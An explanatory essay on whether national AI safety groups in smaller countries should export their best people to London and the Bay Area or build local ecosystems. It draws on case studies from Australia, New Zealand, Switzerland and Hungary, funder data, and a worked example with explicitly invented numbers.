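# Building AI safety work in smaller countries or sending people to London and the Bay Area

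## The two strategies and the brain-drain argument

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on how to control these systems and policy work on how governments and companies should handle them. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. Its main hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area and London, which have enough AI safety employers, funders and researchers that people move there for the work.

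People elsewhere often enter the field through a national group, an organisation that recruits, trains and advises people in one country. Many of these groups come out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Their organisers disagree about what to do with very good members. Some practise talent export, which means finding and training people at home, then helping the strongest move to a hub. Others try to build a local ecosystem of AI safety jobs, organisations, mentors, offices and events within the country so that the same people can stay. Organisers who want people to stay often speak of brain drain, the loss a place suffers when its most capable people leave, including those who would have trained their successors.

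### What a national group does

*The Three Pillars* (Gergő Gáspár, 2026), a guide for people who run local and national groups, describes the basic work. The group runs introductory courses on the main ideas. The organiser then meets the most promising participants one to one, suggests what they might do next and urges them to apply for particular openings. The group also introduces members to one another and sends them to conferences. Gáspár checks in with longer-standing members every four to six months. He once wrongly assumed that people who had won a selective place or a job no longer needed help. He advises new organisers to leave visitor programmes, conferences and research fellowships for later, because these take experience and funders want a track record first.

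Both strategies need this groundwork, and they diverge only when a member is ready for full-time work. An exporting group points that person to a programme such as the fellowship at MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers. The autumn 2026 fellowship ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London and offered mentors, $5,000 a month, housing, and help with immigration for the Berkeley office. An exporting group also has to plan for losing its own leaders. In a comment on *Small EA Groups and Invisible Impact*, an essay by a member of the Edinburgh EA group, the organiser of AI Safety Brisbane said they told members openly that some of them would leave for London or the Bay Area. The organiser was considering handover plans like those of university groups, which regularly lose members to graduation.

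Building at home takes more work than sending people abroad. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* centres its proposal on a co-working space for new organisations, independent researchers, students and people working remotely for employers elsewhere. The space would also coordinate the city's groups and events.

### Where the jobs are

There seems to be no current count of AI safety jobs by city. An older one appears in a reply to *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a question on the discussion site LessWrong. Of the 112 AI safety and policy roles then listed on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London and 35 were elsewhere or remote.

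For recent years, the best substitute is a count by employer. Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses three years of postings on the same board, up to March 2026. AI companies posted 645 of the jobs, including 253 from Anthropic, which is headquartered in San Francisco. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body in London that tests advanced AI systems, posted another 215. Together, Anthropic and UK AISI account for about one posting in eight. This is only a rough guide to location, since 540 organisations posted jobs and large companies hire in several cities.

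According to LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest AI safety organisations, moved to the Bay Area in 2005. The charity evaluator GiveWell followed in 2013 and 80,000 Hours in 2016. Funders and technology companies were already there, and each organisation that moved gave others more reason to follow.

Potential recruits are much more spread out than the jobs. In *EA Survey 2024*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss found that 6.7% of respondents lived in London and 5.7% in the Bay Area, while a majority lived outside the major hubs. Most members of the effective altruism movement do not work on AI safety, but many national groups recruit from them. In many countries, 40% to 80% of respondents belonged to a local group, compared with 22% in the United States and 26% in the United Kingdom. Elsey and Moss warn that keen group leaders may have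 inflated the figures for small countries by urging everyone to take the survey.

### The case for moving

The argument for sending people abroad is that most cutting-edge AI development will probably take place in the United States. A safety researcher in the Bay Area can talk to the people who build the systems, learn from experienced colleagues and hear about jobs early. Immigration law makes this unfair, because it admits some people and excludes others of equal ability. Advocates accept this, but reply that a group still needs to explain clearly how its efforts lead to people doing the most important work. Even the British government's institute, UK AISI, chose to open an office in the area. Its *Announcing our San Francisco office* lists the reasons as hiring more talent, working closely with its American counterpart and engaging with AI researchers.

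Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, collected several career stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Max Nadeau, then a student at Harvard, went to the Bay Area expecting to stay three days and stayed six weeks. The visit led to an internship at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory in Berkeley, where he got to know the person who later offered him a job at Coefficient Giving. Ryan Kidd helped run an EA group at the University of Queensland during a physics doctorate, met many future colleagues at a workshop in Berkeley in 2022, and now directs MATS. Bergal acknowledges that she partly cherry-picked the stories. They show how a few weeks in a hub can lead to a job, but not how often that happens.

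A local group may have an advantage in some important work that depends less on being in London or the Bay Area. The obvious candidate is advising its own government, since the relevant officials are in the national capital. Funding is an obstacle, though. Gáspár points out that Coefficient Giving and several other funders do not regard lobbying and advocacy as field-building (work that increases the number and skill of people working on a problem), so a group cannot spend a field-building grant on them.

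The hubs are also expensive. matthes (2026), in *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, describes repeated calls to move to the Bay Area but remains unconvinced. matthes argues that people who can do most of their work from anywhere could live somewhere cheaper and use the savings to donate or to make a high-impact career easier to sustain. How widely this applies depends on how many such jobs there are, and many employers want their staff in the office at least part of the time.

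### The case for staying

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues for hubs in more cities mainly because a field that requires relocation loses experienced professionals, including people who might have founded organisations. A new graduate can move to California fairly easily, but a forty-year-old with a mortgage, a partner's career and children at school often cannot, however convinced of the risk. The essay also argues that more centres would reduce groupthink, since the British and Californian wings of the field already have different priorities and their disagreements improve the work on both sides.

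The same essay sets out four objections. The people who could set up a hub well have other valuable things to do. People won't gather without a co-working space, but opening one makes sense only once it has users. The space costs money, although the author thinks money is rarely what holds the field back. Finally, concentration may be so productive that anything keeping people away from the existing hubs does net harm, even if it helps those who could never have moved. Smaller countries face a further difficulty, because the essay's candidates for new hubs are places like Seattle, Los Angeles and Montreal, which already have many technology workers. A country with a few hundred machine-learning specialists might never have enough people to fill a co-working space.

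Departures can also end the group that produced the talent. The fullest account of this comes from the rationality community, a network that formed around LessWrong and the practice of clearer reasoning. Many of its members came to see AI as a threat to human survival. Evan Gaensbauer, an organiser in Vancouver, gathered stories from several cities in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018). Melbourne had built a community second only to the Bay Area's, with nonprofits, start-ups and shared houses. Then much of its core left for Berkeley at once. Helen Toner, an Australian AI policy researcher, told Gaensbauer she was uneasy that a whole generation had left together. The city's EA group grew at about the same time and the community recovered, which Gaensbauer attributed to luck. Seattle lost at least half a dozen members in under two years, including some organisers, and survived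 by merging with the local EA group.

According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, most of the New York community's leading members went to Berkeley, and the community collapsed for years. He said he no longer put effort into the New York group because he expected Berkeley to recruit anyone he developed. If other organisers reason the same way, a place can lose the benefit of training before anyone has left. *One hub, or many?* (2020) extends the worry to newcomers, who face a higher bar if they have to move to California for good conversation instead of going to the nearest meetup.

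Gaensbauer concluded that local groups were sending their best people to Berkeley faster than they could train replacements, and that if enough groups failed at once, Berkeley would run out of recruits too. By that reasoning, even people who favor sending talent to Berkeley should want the local groups to survive.

All of this is participants' testimony. Gaensbauer did not count departures across cities or ask what those who left went on to achieve, and people who feel abandoned have more reason to tell their story than people who do not. Gaensbauer wrote that Seattle's reading group had stopped meeting regularly for over a year, but its founder replied that, as far as they knew, it had never taken a significant break. A New Yorker in the same discussion reported new members and a new venue within a few months. These were also mostly volunteer clubs, whereas a national group with a salaried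 director can at least advertise the job if the director leaves.

By July 2022 Gaensbauer had changed his mind about much of it. In *Changes in Community Dynamics* he leaned towards the view that AI risk had become too urgent, and AI development too concentrated in the Bay Area, to justify dispersing the community. He still feared that organisers would leave faster than groups could replace them. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which funds some city and national groups, was then advertising its organiser grants partly as preparation for jobs elsewhere in the movement.

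### The reply that people follow jobs

Critics of the brain-drain argument think it misdescribes why people leave. The Bay Area attracts people because it has employers, and the people who enjoy running a group are often the ones who want to work for those employers. One commenter on Gaensbauer's essay objected to the word "raiding" because "the people who migrate have agency". The commenter added that a technical researcher in Japan could probably do more good by joining an established team, most of which were in the Bay Area, than by trying to start one at home. If that is right, appeals to loyalty will do little to keep people. To keep them, a group needs local employers, remote jobs, organisers who do not want to work elsewhere, or enough members to replace those who leave.

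Organisers may also misjudge the loss because, as *Small EA Groups and Invisible Impact* observes, members who stay come to meetings and talk about their achievements, while the group doesn't see the work of those who left. The Edinburgh group had come to feel that Oxford was taking its best people, a feeling the author later saw as tribal. A Hungarian organiser replied that if a few individuals produce most of a group's impact, helping them do more matters more than what is best for the group. The organiser also saw some value in local organisations, as cheaper places to gain skills before joining international ones.

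### A worked example with invented numbers

These arguments support different conclusions because they concern different quantities: what the organiser gains by moving, and what the group loses while nobody runs it. The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how the two interact.

Whether the field gains when an organiser moves to a hub can depend on how soon someone takes over their group. Suppose the organiser's own work is worth 1 unit a year at home and 2 in a hub, so the move gains 5 units over five years. Suppose also that the group supplies 2 new workers a year, half of whom would have entered the field anyway, so its counterfactual contribution is 1 worker a year. Each worker is worth 5 units over five years. If nobody takes over for two years, the field loses 2 workers, or 10 units, which is twice what the move gained. If a successor starts after six months, the loss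 is 2.5 units and the move is a net gain.

In that calculation, the new workers stay in their home country. If they move to hubs too, each is worth 10 units instead of 5. The six-month gap then loses 5 units, and the organiser's move only breaks even.

| Gap before a successor starts | Net result if new workers stay home | Net result if new workers also move |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | +2.5 | 0 |
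| One year | 0 | −5 |
| Two years | −5 | −15 |

Placing a higher value on hubs therefore does less to strengthen the organiser's case for moving than one might expect, because it also raises the value of the recruits. If a year in a hub is worth 10 units instead of 2 and everyone moves, the organiser gains 45 units over five years, but a one-year gap in the group's courses still loses 50 units. However, the example favours the group by assuming that people who miss a course this year never enter the field later, and that the successor gives up nothing valuable to take the job.

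It may also overstate how many people the group recruits. Gáspár estimates that roughly 1 to 5 of every 100 people who take an introductory course eventually move into EA or AI safety work, depending on how selective the course is. To supply 2 workers a year, a group would have to teach between 40 and 200 people annually. At the 1% rate, a group that teaches 40 people produces 0.4 workers a year, of whom 0.2 are counterfactual. A two-year gap then loses 2 units, or 4 if the recruits move, and the organiser should go in either case. The brain-drain argument is thus much stronger for a group that recruits well than for one that recruits few people. Gáspár's figure is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and he stresses that a small number of participants account for most of the impact, so a year without courses might make no difference or might lose one of those participants.

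### The funders and their evidence

Two funders have paid for much of the work that national groups do. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Bergal reports that its team for capacity building, its term for field-building, gave away over $150 million in 2025 with 11 staff. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, now gives about $3 million a year, mostly in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.

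Bergal defends this spending with what she calls the multiplier effect. A person who spends a little time bringing one equally talented friend into the field for life has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution. The argument depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and on how easily others can be persuaded. Bergal thinks that many recent hires at leading safety organisations could found or help build capacity-building organisations, and would have more impact if they did. This casts doubt on the assumption that an organiser who leaves a group for a research or policy job in a hub will have more impact there.

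Bergal's main evidence that such efforts change careers is a survey her team ran in 2023. The team asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named the EA Global and EAGx conferences. Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations it was evaluating, and that people may have thought of those organisations because their funder was asking. She also notes that the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022.

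The survey gives some support to the belief that groups matter, and so to the view that a long gap in organising is harmful. It cannot settle where people should work, because it covered what had shaped careers and did not compare what similar people achieve at home and in a hub. It also reached only people already in the field or close to it. The 329 respondents would not include someone who took a course in a small country, could not get a visa, found no job at home and went back to ordinary software work, or someone who took the same course and lost interest.

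## Australia and New Zealand: training people at home and creating jobs for them

In 2024 Yanni Kyriacos, who ran the group AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AIS ANZ), tried to find out what was keeping people in the two countries out of the field. Kyriacos interviewed 35 people, then surveyed 37 current and aspiring AI safety workers, who rated possible barriers from 0 to 5. The lack of local, well-paid jobs had the highest average rating, 3.11.

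Governance people, who work on laws, policy and institutions, rated the lack of jobs highest, at 3.46, while technical people rated the lack of mentors highest, at 3.30. If the ratings are right, the two groups need different help. A policy specialist in Canberra mainly needs a job, and moving abroad may not help much because governments often reserve sensitive posts for their own citizens. A new technical researcher with a salary in Sydney would still need someone experienced to advise on which experiments are worth running, and most people who can do that live in the hubs. A few months abroad, or a supervisor on a video call, might help that researcher more than a local job.

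But with only 37 people split by type of work, a few different answers could reverse the order in either group. The respondents were also answering the director of a group that hoped to solve the listed problems. Some were only guessing at what held them back, since a person who blamed the shortage of local jobs might not have been hired even if there had been more. Because the top barrier combined location with pay, we can't tell from its score how many people would have taken a lower salary to stay.

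### One full-time director

Kyriacos and a co-founder, Chris Leong, ran AIS ANZ part-time until April 2024, normally for less than ten hours a week between them. A $77,000 grant from the LTFF then paid for Kyriacos to direct it full-time for a year. (Amounts here are in US dollars unless marked A$.) With that money about to run out, Kyriacos asked funders for another $121,070 in *Year 2 Funding Proposal* (2025) and warned that the group would otherwise have to rely on volunteers.

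Kyriacos, the director, had found that people lacked well-paid local jobs and was about to lose such a job. About $96,000 of the request was for the director's salary of A$150,000, slightly less than Kyriacos had earned in a corporate job three years earlier. According to the proposal, a lower salary would add to the pressure to return to the private sector.

AIS ANZ had three goals: a larger and better pool of talent, stronger local networks, and new AI safety jobs, collaborations and organisations in the region. A group that sends people abroad could share the first two. The third would make AIS ANZ a builder of a local ecosystem, but it had the vaguest targets. Kyriacos set a target of 966 newsletter subscribers but left the targets for successful grant applications and job moves to be confirmed. The only numerical target under the third goal was at least five collaborative projects.

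Over ten months of full-time work, newsletter subscribers rose from 118 to 454, and monthly meetups in six cities drew more than 350 different people. A careers conference sold out more than four weeks early. Kyriacos calculated that the meetups had created more than 700 connections at no more than $6 each, but such figures were partly guesswork. For the conference, Kyriacos assumed that each of about 55 attendees met at least three new people, and estimated that this made possibly more than 100 connections. Three each would make about 83, since every connection involves two people.

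There was much less evidence about careers and local jobs. Kyriacos had held about 45 career-advice calls but did not report what the callers did next. A series of online sessions with hiring managers contributed to more than 65 applications from the region to LawAI, a legal research organisation, and helped one candidate reach a work trial elsewhere. The proposal listed no new full-time job in the region apart from the director's own. Ten months is a short time to create employers, and Kyriacos pointed out that a sole employee has to choose between measuring programmes and running them.

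The group seems not to have raised the money, at least not on Manifund, a website where donors fund published proposals. Kyriacos's account there shows $14,901 for a training course and $5,167 for an office in Sydney, but nothing towards the $121,070. Another funder could have paid the group directly, but Kyriacos has since given up the directorship and now directs the training course.

AIS ANZ is still active as a partner in a plan for New Zealand's first AI safety co-working space, in Christchurch. Emma Humphrey, who organised the country's first AI safety conference, sought a year's rent for the space in a Manifund appeal, *Launch New Zealand's first AI safety co-working space/events hub*. She gives the lack of local jobs as one reason for the plan. Several AI safety consultants in New Zealand work alone from home, so newcomers can meet them only at local meetups and annual conferences.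 An office would make them easier to find, but it would not by itself provide paid AI safety work.

### Fourteen Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which Kyriacos now directs, grew out of AIS ANZ. It is for people who cannot leave a job, a degree or a family for months to train overseas. The first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne for 14 full Saturdays from March to May 2025. Participants worked in pairs through parts of ARENA, a five-week full-time course in the engineering skills that safety research requires. They studied the basics of neural networks, then the inner workings of language models, then how to design tests of what a model can do. Each participant spent the last three weeks on a project. A teaching assistant helped remotely, which partly made up for the shortage of local mentors.

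Forty-six people applied to TARA, 21 got places and 19 finished. Each participant paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back on completing the course. On average, the finishers thought they would have had a 42% chance of getting through the ARENA curriculum on their own. If those estimates are right, about 8 of the 19 would have got through it anyway, and the other 11 did so because of the course. However, people are poor judges of what they would have done, and TARA covered only part of the ARENA material.

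The cohort cost A$18,880, or about A$899 per person. This is very cheap for technical training, but volunteers organised the classes and both venues were free. The figure probably also leaves out Kyriacos's time, which the LTFF grant paid for. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, a report on the course, estimates that the format would normally cost a fifth to a fifteenth as much as an in-person fellowship, and that the first cohort may have cost less than a twentieth as much because of its unusual circumstances.

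Soon after the course ended, one participant had accepted an offer from a research programme and three had found part-time AI safety roles through their projects. Zac Broeren, who now runs TARA with Kyriacos, reports in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* that of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom the team tracked, 9 had found a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. That is 60%, above Kyriacos's target of more than 50%, but his target did not count fellowships. If the four graduates who weren't tracked found neither, the rate falls to 47%.

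Nobody knows how many of the nine would have got there without the course. People who give up 14 Saturdays are already keen, and the organisers chose them from a larger group. Comparing them with the 25 applicants who missed out would help, even if those applicants were somewhat weaker to begin with.

It is also unclear how many of the nine stayed in Australia. The organisers designed TARA partly to prepare people for selective programmes such as MATS in Berkeley and LASR in London, and afterwards thought they should have done more to steer graduates towards them. A graduate might also take a part-time role in Melbourne. The same Saturday training therefore supports both sending people abroad and building the field locally, and the organisers don't have to choose between the two until someone finishes.

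TARA has since spread beyond Australia. For the first round of 2026, it accepted about 75 people in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. For the second round, Broeren lists twelve possible cities, including Auckland, which would give New Zealand its first cohort. The first-round participants finished in mid-2026, so one-year career results won't exist until 2027.

### The emigrant who paid for it

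Ryan Kidd, the former Queensland student organiser who now helps lead MATS in Berkeley, is himself an example of talent export. He funded TARA's first cohort through a regrant, an arrangement in which a donor lets someone else decide where the money goes.

Kidd then did the same for the office in Sydney, and explained why in a comment on Kyriacos's *Bridge Funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*. MATS had accepted about 12 Australians, around 4% of its alumni, and they had done well. Australians can also move to London or the Bay Area fairly easily, because they can get British and American work visas, including the E-3, a US visa reserved for them. Kidd gave this as a reason to fund an office in Sydney, and evidently saw no conflict between helping people work in Australia and making it easier for them to leave.

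The two projects received about $20,000 through Manifund. The money was useful to a group that had to find $121,070 to keep its director, and it came from Kidd, who might have been counted as a loss when he left Brisbane. Had he stayed, he might have trained more students in Queensland, but he would have known less about what MATS looks for and would probably not have had money to give. Kidd is only one emigrant, and an unusually successful one. The case for sending people abroad would be stronger if someone had asked the other Australians who went through MATS whether they had since helped anyone at home. Kidd also disclosed personal ties to the Australian groups and an unpaid role as an adviser to AIS ANZ, so he was not an impartial judge of them.

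### An office in Sydney

Kyriacos opened the Sydney AI Safety Hub in March 2025 with eight desks at the University of Sydney. The first two months cost $5,167. Kyriacos hoped that in its first year the hub would have at least 30 members and lead to at least five joint projects or job moves that would not have happened otherwise. Kidd thought Australia should have such an office but worried that Sydney might not have enough strong researchers or new organisations to fill it. As far as he knew, the university had no dedicated AI safety research group.

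Kyriacos no longer runs the office, which is now called the Sydney AI Safety Space. Its directors are Broeren and Hunter Jay, both volunteers. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund kept it going with a $38,000 grant in June 2025, and Brayden McLean, who works at Anthropic, gave $10,000 a year later. Membership grew from 10 in June 2025 to 17 in April 2026 and has since passed 20, short of the original target of 30 in the first year. Some members work for Australian organisations and others for foreign ones, such as FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley.

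The office has also helped to create an employer, which was the hardest of AIS ANZ's goals. Sean Peters, Jack Payne and Slava Chalnev were working there separately before they founded Lyptus Research, which has Jay on its board. Lyptus measures the length of hacking tasks that AI systems can complete, adapting a method that METR, an independent evaluator in Berkeley, developed for other kinds of work. Jay gives the office only some of the credit. The founders might well have met anyway in such a small community, but daily contact let them see how well they worked together before starting an organisation.

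Jay and Broeren now want to offer up to twelve grants of A$6,000, each enough to support someone for the first six weeks of a project. They think Peters's early work on hacking would have been a good candidate. The grants would be a cheap way to test whether a lack of money stops people from starting projects at home. The directors worry most that members will move to other hubs, chiefly San Francisco, and leave too few people to make the office worthwhile. They think this is less likely now than a year ago.

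A local group may collapse when its organiser leaves, as Melbourne's rationality community nearly did. AIS ANZ lost its full-time director, but Kyriacos stayed in the country and kept the course going, while others took over the office. In early 2026 Leong, the co-founder who had moved on, returned with Payne to run the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, a mostly in-person summer programme, from the same office. This is encouraging for local groups, but it does not show how they would cope if all these people emigrated at once.

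### A government employer

In November 2025 the Australian government announced an AI safety institute. Local groups had been pressing politicians to take AI risks seriously for some years. The policy charity Good Ancestors held public consultation events on AI regulation, AIS ANZ recruited participants for them, and the two ran grassroots campaigns together. Kyriacos once emailed 21 requests to Australian politicians as an experiment and got four meetings. How much any of this influenced the decision is hard to say, since other governments had already set up similar institutes.

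When recruitment began in December, Good Ancestors argued in *Join the Founding Team* (2025) that Australians could have an unusually large counterfactual impact by applying. Britain and the United States have established routes into AI safety jobs, so an employer there who loses one good candidate can usually find another. Australia has far fewer candidates, and the gap between the best and the next best is probably wider.

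Despite the advantages of a hub, someone could add more by taking a job elsewhere if the runner-up for that job would do much less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best applicant for a post in London would do work worth 10 units a year and the runner-up 9. The best applicant adds 1 unit by taking the job. For a post in Canberra, the best applicant's work might be worth only 5 units a year, but if the runner-up's would be worth 2, the best applicant adds 3 by taking it.

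The argument fails if the Australian post has too little influence for the gap to matter. That depends partly on whether a country without leading AI companies can affect them. Good Ancestors thinks it can, and cites plain tobacco packaging, which other countries copied from Australia. The calculation also leaves out what the new recruit would otherwise be doing. According to Good Ancestors, technology companies and international nonprofits were already competing for the same few Australians, so if the institute hires someone away from a small local organisation, that organisation will struggle to replace them.

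The institute accepted only Australian citizens, which kept the pool of candidates small and excluded most New Zealanders. Staff could live anywhere in Australia. Good Ancestors also tried to reach Australians overseas by advertising information sessions at times that suited people in America and Europe, and by offering advice on partner visas and moving home. If these people return, talent export looks less like a permanent loss, because their years in London or San Francisco serve as training for a job in Australia. There was some doubt that they would want to. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) describes a Good Ancestors poll of 139 professionals, who were excited about the institute but warned that bureaucracy could put off the best candidates.

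The institute's first head, Kate Conroy, started in May 2026. According to ABC News (2026), Conroy has a doctorate in philosophy and had worked on the responsible use of AI for the Queensland government and the Royal Australian Air Force. Paul Salmon followed in July as head of safety science research. The assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech that month, that the team also included people who had worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind. At least one staff member uses the Sydney office. The institute has therefore hired both people who built their careers largely in Australia and people with experience in a hub, but nobody outside the selection process can tell how much stronger they were than the other candidates.

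Charlton also reported that Australia's AI Safety Institute had begun testing the most advanced AI models in its first month, though he did not name the models or describe any results. The institute is working with the Gradient Institute, a Sydney research organisation, to study what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads a second project on how people can supervise very capable systems, and Charlton expected results before the end of 2026. The AI Safety Institute has signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share methods and findings. It also has agreements with leading AI companies, according to its *About us* page.

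All this has to fit into a budget of A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, compared with A$120 million a year for UK AISI, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. Even Singapore spends about A$11 million a year on its institute, as the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall notes in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). A budget this small limits how many Australians the institute can employ and what they can do. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that the institute would have to choose its priorities carefully.

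Australia may soon have more government jobs in AI safety. The institute only advises, but in November 2026 the government announced plans for a regulator that could enforce standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the plan as a response to a breach of a health department website. A regulator with that power would give Australian governance specialists a much stronger reason to stay or come back.

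## Switzerland, Hungary, Serbia and Portugal: four approaches in Europe

### Making Zurich worth moving to

In 2026 a full-time organiser at EA Switzerland, the national effective altruism group, argued that such groups should expect their most committed members to leave for a hub, and should try to create a hub of their own. Local groups do well under a great organiser and become inactive when that person leaves. London, Oxford and the Bay Area are exceptions because people keep moving there for work. A national group should therefore work out which of its cities could attract people in the same way, and put most of its effort there.

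The Swiss group chose Zurich, which has two large universities and offices of Google, Microsoft and IBM. Its shared office, PEAKS, has about 15 desks, according to mariuswenk, a programme manager at EA Switzerland. Open Philanthropy gave CHF 90,756, then about $101,000, for a Zurich co-working space for people working on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. The organiser thinks such an office can be small, because the first like-minded colleague matters most and few people want more than about six.

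EA Switzerland offers little support in Basel, Lucerne and Bern. It helps promising organisers who turn up there, but expects them to leave and thinks it takes too much work to keep a group going in a city that will never be a hub. It might reconsider if it had more staff. The policy disadvantages people less in Switzerland than it would in Australia, because all three cities are about an hour from Zurich by train.

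Zurich seems to have enough people to support local AI safety work. Zurich AI Safety, a volunteer group that began as a reading group, received more than 350 applications for a one-day event in September 2025, and over 200 people came. In early 2026 it advertised for its first full-time director, with funding for 14 months at CHF 75,000 a year. The director would advise students and technology workers and put them in touch with programmes such as MATS, so the group will continue to send people abroad while it builds up AI safety work in Zurich.

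The job was open only to people with a Swiss work permit or citizenship of Switzerland, the EU or another European Free Trade Association country. Zurich is the easier move for EU citizens, who now need a visa to work in London, but moving there is much harder for Serbians and Indians.

Zurich loses people to local employers as well as to other countries. In its 2024 strategy, EA Switzerland complained that it had too few local projects to offer, and that Google, Meta, IBM and the finance companies drew in engineers who might have worked on something more useful. A local safety organisation could recruit some of them, though a salary of CHF 75,000 is unlikely to attract many people from Google.

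### Starting organisations so that people can apply for jobs

The Swiss organiser thinks a national group's main task is to start new organisations, because far more people will apply for a job than for a grant. For each of its recent projects, EA Switzerland raised the money itself and advertised a post, and more than 30 people applied.

The organiser sets out the process in stages, with rough costs. A written assessment of whether the country has any advantage in working on a problem costs less than $5,000. A trial costs $5,000 to $30,000 and succeeds if someone outside the group contributes their own time or money, such as a professor who gives up a weekend. Twenty people attending a free event with catering is very little evidence of success. Paying the first employee costs $100,000 to $250,000, and an organisation with two to five staff costs $300,000 to $1 million. The organiser says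 the national group should then give up control of the organisation on a fixed date, with a written handover.

One of the organiser's tests, directly relevant to brain drain, is whether the next round of a programme slips if the founder takes two months off. If it does, the organisation still depends on the founder. The organiser thinks most grant-funded national groups, including EA Switzerland, no longer depend on their founders in this way, although they have usually had only one or two paid staff.

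Two Swiss organisations have become fully independent. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance began as a working group at EA Geneva and is now a think tank in the city. Pivotal Research began as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, hosted by EA Switzerland, and now runs a fellowship in London. Pivotal may well do more good there, but it does not help make Zurich a hub.

Thirty applicants for a post may also include no one who could lead a new organisation. The organiser calls such people captains and admits not knowing where they will come from. The plan makes them harder to find because it calls for fewer introductory courses open to everyone, where many of today's organisers started. The organiser suggests looking in university start-up programmes instead, but has not yet tried this.

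### What funders changed in 2026

The organiser estimates that roughly 25 national and city EA groups worldwide employ the equivalent of 40 to 50 full-time staff. Many of these groups relied on Community Building Grants, a programme that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has run since 2018. The organiser reports that the programme began offering only grants in early 2026, when EA Funds took over the decisions and CEA ended most of its other support.

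CEA's own announcement, *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (Naomi N, 2026), largely confirms this. It explains that CEA wanted programmes it could copy from place to place, but could not write a standard playbook for national groups because the best ones worked in different ways and their results depended heavily on who led them. CEA stopped the regular check-ins and the grantees' retreat in its existing form, and it expects that recruiting and keeping good organisers may become harder. The transfer of decisions to EA Funds took longer than the organiser's summary implies. In September, the EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants* still described it as under way.

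The programme funds eleven groups in 2026, including those in Switzerland and Australia, and remains closed to new applicants. Groups in Hungary, Serbia and Portugal are not among the eleven. They can apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, another part of EA Funds, where they compete with every other kind of project.

Coefficient Giving opened another source of money in the spring with its *RFP on Effective Careers*, which invited proposals from organisations that help people into high-impact work. The Swiss organiser says that some national groups won grants from it, but that the money was explicitly not for general community building. The call does not state this exclusion, but everything it lists as eligible concerns careers, such as advice, fellowships and matching people with employers. Most grants were to last one or two years and be non-renewable by default.

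The results came out in August. Coefficient Giving gave 28 organisations a total of $13.1 million, well above the $5 million it had planned, according to its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). Grants most often went to EA-affiliated career advice and fellowship programmes in Sweden, France, Israel, Norway, Estonia and Poland. Coefficient Giving judged these programmes by how many people they could move into high-impact careers relative to their cost.

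That measure counts a job in London the same as a job at home. A group whose funding depends on it has little reason to spend two years starting a local employer instead of preparing people for existing jobs abroad. But the call also funded incubators, so a group with the Swiss organiser's plans could have made a case for funding.

The response also casts some doubt on the claim that few people apply for grants. Coefficient Giving had estimated a 25% chance of getting more than 40 applications, and it got 474. But many of the winners were established programmes, while the Swiss claim is about individuals without an organisation.

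### Hungary and the case for local courses

AI Safety Hungary grew out of the national EA group in 2022. Its founder, Gergő Gáspár, had started with a university club in Budapest three years earlier. In November 2024 Open Philanthropy gave it $22,450 for seminars, career guidance for talented people, and support for fellowships run by local groups. Gáspár's profile, under the username gergo, describes the group as having more than two full-time staff. The grant would not have paid for even two for long, so the group must have had other income. There seems to be no public count of how many careers the grant changed.

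Organisers who want to teach a course are often told to just send people to BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs online AI safety courses worldwide. Gáspár argued in 2025 that this advice was harmful. At the time, BlueDot accepted 28% of applicants to its technical course and 47% to its governance course, and someone who missed a deadline could wait months for the next round. He had met rejected applicants he thought were promising. A BlueDot employee told him they had too, and that the reason for the rejection was often a poor application.

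AI Safety Hungary's course took in many people who had missed BlueDot's deadline or failed to get a place. Like BlueDot's, it was online, and its students came from around the world. They needed another course, and it did not matter to them that the organisers were in Hungary.

Gáspár's other reasons depend more on location. A young person may give AI safety a fairer hearing when a friend brings them to a local group. Running a course also trains the organiser, in a field where entry-level jobs are scarce. Local groups can also lead to new organisations and support researchers. BlueDot came out of EA Cambridge. In Amsterdam, the office that EA Netherlands hosts helped the founders of Timaeus, a research organisation, start working together. EA Sweden acted as the formal employer for six people in one year, which let them take research grants without setting up their own organisations. Gáspár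 picked these cases because they went well, and a fair test would also count the groups that taught courses for years and produced nothing.

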